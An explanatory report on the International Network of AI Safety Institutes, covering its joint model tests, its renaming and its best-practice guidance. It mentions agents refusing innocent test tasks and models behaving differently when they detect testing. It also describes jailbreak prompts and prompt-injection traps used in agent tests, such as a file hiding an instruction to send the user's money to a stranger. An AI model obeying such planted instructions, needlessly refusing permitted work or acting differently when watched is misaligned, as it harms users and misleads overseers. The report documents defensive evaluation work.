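Hogarth seems to have said almost nothing in public about the network since 20 May 2024. He wrote that his team would attend the Seoul summit, but there is no sign that he spoke there, and the British announcement of the agreement quotes only Sunak and Donelan. His evidence to the Lords committee came eight months before the summit. In its May 2026 profile, The Star quotes him on the sale of his Anthropic shares and on his belief that government has a role in getting the technology right, but not on the network. Ministers and the institute have since spoken for Britain about the network, but their statements are not evidence of Hogarth's view of how it has turned out.

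## What the network has done since November 2024

The network held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) pointed out that Germany and Italy had signed the statement but took part only through the EU. The US institute became the first chair.

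In their *Mission Statement* (2024), the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes chose four kinds of work: doing research, developing good practice for testing, looking for shared ways to interpret tests, and helping countries at every level of development take part. Each promise contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", as do the promises made in Seoul.

Governments and charities also pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, sound, video and text, but not for testing frontier models. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), South Korea promised $7.2 million over four years, the American aid agency USAID $3.8 million, the Knight Foundation $3 million and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The fact sheet lists no pledge from Britain. The total seems to count only the first year of the Korean money.

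On the same day, the US set up its own taskforce to test models for national security risks, with members from its defence, energy and intelligence agencies. This suggests that countries would continue to do the most sensitive testing themselves.

### The three joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises, all meant more to improve testing methods than to judge particular models. In the pilot, which was finished in time for the network's launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B. They used public tests, including one of school mathematics, that were already too easy to separate the best models.

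Even so, their scores differed. On the mathematics test the US institute got 96.4%, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%, although all three had given the model eight worked examples. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how their software read the answers and how much room it gave the model to reason (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%.

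A reading test produced a wider gap between the institutes' scores, which debugging could not close. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 for the Americans, 77.5 for the Singaporeans and 73.3 for the British. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining their instructions. None of the scores is wrong, but a government that saw only one could easily misjudge the model. The institutes' remedy was to report a range of scores and the settings behind each.

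The second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, was much larger. Singapore led a test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether the models would help with crimes, invade people's privacy or infringe copyright, and whether they could be jailbroken. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

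In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that the two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and they did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

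The automated grader was fast but not always reliable. It disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, the model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the grader had passed the answer because of the warning. For example, when a prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, the model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what the test required. The grader passed the answer, but the human reviewer failed it.

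A shared set of questions can test different things in different countries, even when it is translated correctly. Canadian reviewers, who handled Cantonese, found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright infringement in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016.

Britain led a second part of the exercise, on hacking. Testers gave Mistral Large 40 tasks and 13,000 prompts from a French test, ten times each, and ran all the tasks in both English and Korean. This time the members agreed on their prompts in advance and all used Inspect, the UK institute's free software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits these changes with saving much of the time members had spent reconciling results in the pilot.

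### Testing agents

In the third exercise, published in July 2025, every member except the United States tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap. For example, a file might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or a batch of tweets the agent was asked to post might include a password. The agents worked with simulated tools, so they could not do real damage.

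*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reported average pass rates of 46% for one agent and 23% for the other, well below the rates for chat in the previous exercise. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed an innocent task if it refused to do it or could not use the tools. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English failed in execution. Automated graders also did worse than before. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%.

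For the hacking part, the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 tasks and changed one setting at a time. Most settings didn't matter, though the pilot had given reason to expect that almost all would. Changing the agent's instructions or taking away one of its tools had no significant effect, and the testers learned little more from ten attempts at a task than from five. More randomness in the output hurt one model but not the other. The testers' choice of task set mattered most.

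This helps institutes that want comparable results, because they can focus on agreeing on the tasks and be less strict about some other settings. But the finding comes from two models and one subject, and in the pilot the wording of the instructions had probably changed a score by several points.

The network does not seem to have run a fourth exercise. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for one and found nothing after July 2025. Two members, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, continued on their own. Their paper *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) follows up the finding that agents mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. They tested agents on 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

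### How the network changed its name

The UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and by July the US institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's directors met in Vancouver that month and discussed renaming the network too, but some members opposed it. The head of the South Korean institute described the meeting to Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. He said the members had agreed to keep working together on safety even though their governments' policies were diverging, and that Britain would take over leadership from the US after November. The Australian Department of Industry (2025) lists every member except Kenya as present, including the US.

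The opposition did not last, and at a meeting in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its "Network Coordinator". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for testing to keep up with the technology, but does not explain what had changed since July.

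American politics probably influenced the choice of name. The US institute had already dropped "safety" from its name, and it presents its work as measurement that American companies can rely on, for instance in Keller, Steed and Bergman's *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. It can more easily stay in a network with "measurement" in its name. The name is also accurate, since most of the members' joint work had been measurement, but it leaves out the purpose of that work.

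UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) sets out the members' conclusions from San Diego, which show the same gap. The members agreed on eight principles, including that testers should state their purpose in advance, publish enough for others to repeat the work, and allow for differences of language and culture. They did not agree on whether a test should start from a "risk model", an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. In 2024 they had described studying such risks as their purpose.

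The latest meeting on public record took place in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference. Britain has also continued to make agreements with individual countries, including ones with Australia and Germany in 2026. Germany still has no seat of its own in the network.

### The first best-practice guidance

The network completed its first guidance in time for the Seoul meeting. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's new initials, NAAIMES, is for outside testers who want to run existing tests that software can grade.

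It follows the order in which a tester would work. Testers first decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure. They then look for a test that measures it, and check that the test is neither too easy nor likely to have been in the model's training data. A model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability being tested.

To address the problem from the pilot, where better instructions had raised the score, the network says testers should always grade different models' answers in the same way but need not always use the same prompt. If they want to know how a model responds to a particular prompt, they should keep it fixed. Testers who want to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompt to the model, since they learn little about its abilities from a poor prompt.

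Adapting prompts creates a new risk that testers will keep adjusting them to suit the particular questions in the test. The network therefore advises dividing the questions into three sets. Testers use a handful to explore, typically 70–80% to refine their methods, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. With a 200-question test, a tester might explore with 4 questions, refine on 146 and keep 50 unseen until the end.

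Other advice also reflects the joint tests. Testers should check automated graders against human judgement on a sample of answers, run each question several times and keep complete logs. They should also read some of the logs, because a model may have found the answers online or behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested.

This is sensible advice, and a new institute could save months by following it. But the network left out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, studies of whether a model gives people real help with a harmful task, and how to interpret results. These are the harder parts of a safety institute's work, and the UK institute had been doing several of them since 2024. The network promises in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) to focus particularly on agents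 next.

Some members published their own essays on the open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about testing methods, except where details of weapons tests, hacking tests or jailbreaks could help someone do harm. France's institute advised testers with little money to first ask what decision a test will inform, and to start with a cheap version of the test.

### Criticisms and replies

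Before the launch, CSIS complained that the governments had set no specific goals, and that the G7, the UN, the OECD and others were already competing for the time of the few officials who understood AI. Adan, Guest and Araujo thought the network was more a gathering of organisations than an organisation itself. They proposed creating a secretariat and limiting full membership to countries with working institutes. They also wanted the members to agree on what belongs in a company's safety framework, which is its published plan for the precautions it will take as its models become more capable.

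The network has answered part of this by narrowing its work. Synthetic content was one of three priorities in San Francisco, but since the network changed its name, nearly everything its members have published together has been about how to test models, which none of the older bodies specialises in. However, the 2026 guidance does not cover company safety frameworks, which more directly influence what companies do.

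#### Unequal members

The members' unequal resources are a harder problem to fix. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recorded what each institute did in the three exercises, and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading method. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, languages whose speakers had little say over the graders.

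Canada's case shows that national wealth is not the whole explanation, and Adan and colleagues concede that they can't tell from the records whether either country wanted a larger part. Some specialisation is also the point of a network, since Hogarth and others had hoped it would spare institutes from repeating each other's work. Kenya's role did grow, from checking answers in the second exercise to designing tasks in the third. Still, an institute that can't run a test itself has to trust other institutes' results, and can't investigate a local danger that interests nobody else. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead some part of the work. Direct access should be fairly easy to arrange, since most of the models tested so far have been free to download.

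#### Access without legal powers

There is no sign that the network has jointly tested an unreleased model, as the UK and US institutes did in 2024. Most members can't compel a company to provide one. Adan, Guest and Araujo warned that companies might become less willing to give one institute access if they knew it would pass its findings to nine others. They suggested keeping the most sensitive methods among countries that already share intelligence. That is realistic, but it would leave the weaker members further behind.

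The network has no legal powers, but it can influence members that do, such as the EU's AI Office. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for tests to be valid and reproducible. CSIS said the Office might draw on the network's work when deciding what to require. If it does, voluntary methods could become mandatory for companies that want to sell in Europe. But this would not improve Kenya's access to models before their release.

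#### The United States and China

The network also depends heavily on the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies. The US was the network's first chair, and although it took no part in the third exercise, it has not left. NIST, the US standards agency, publicised the network's principles under the new name in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and the 2026 guidance builds on an American document. In the exercise the US missed, the other members still used hacking tests that the US institute had adapted. The network has survived a change of American government, but it has lost its original name and perhaps some of its purpose.

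China has never been a member, although it signed the Bletchley Declaration and its companies make some of the best open-weight models. Adan, Guest and Araujo expected the US and its allies to resist admitting the Chinese government. They suggested bringing in Chinese university centres, technical research groups or individual scientists as associates or observers, who could join particular projects without a vote or full access. In July 2026 the network listed the same ten members as at its launch.

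In September 2026 Axios reported that the US and China had agreed, outside the network, to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. A direct channel may well be more useful in a crisis than a seat at a technical workshop. But an incident report is of limited use if the two sides measure a model's abilities differently, and the network is the body that has worked on that problem. China's testers can read the published guidance, and institutes elsewhere can download and test Chinese open-weight models, but neither helps with a Chinese model that its developer has not released.
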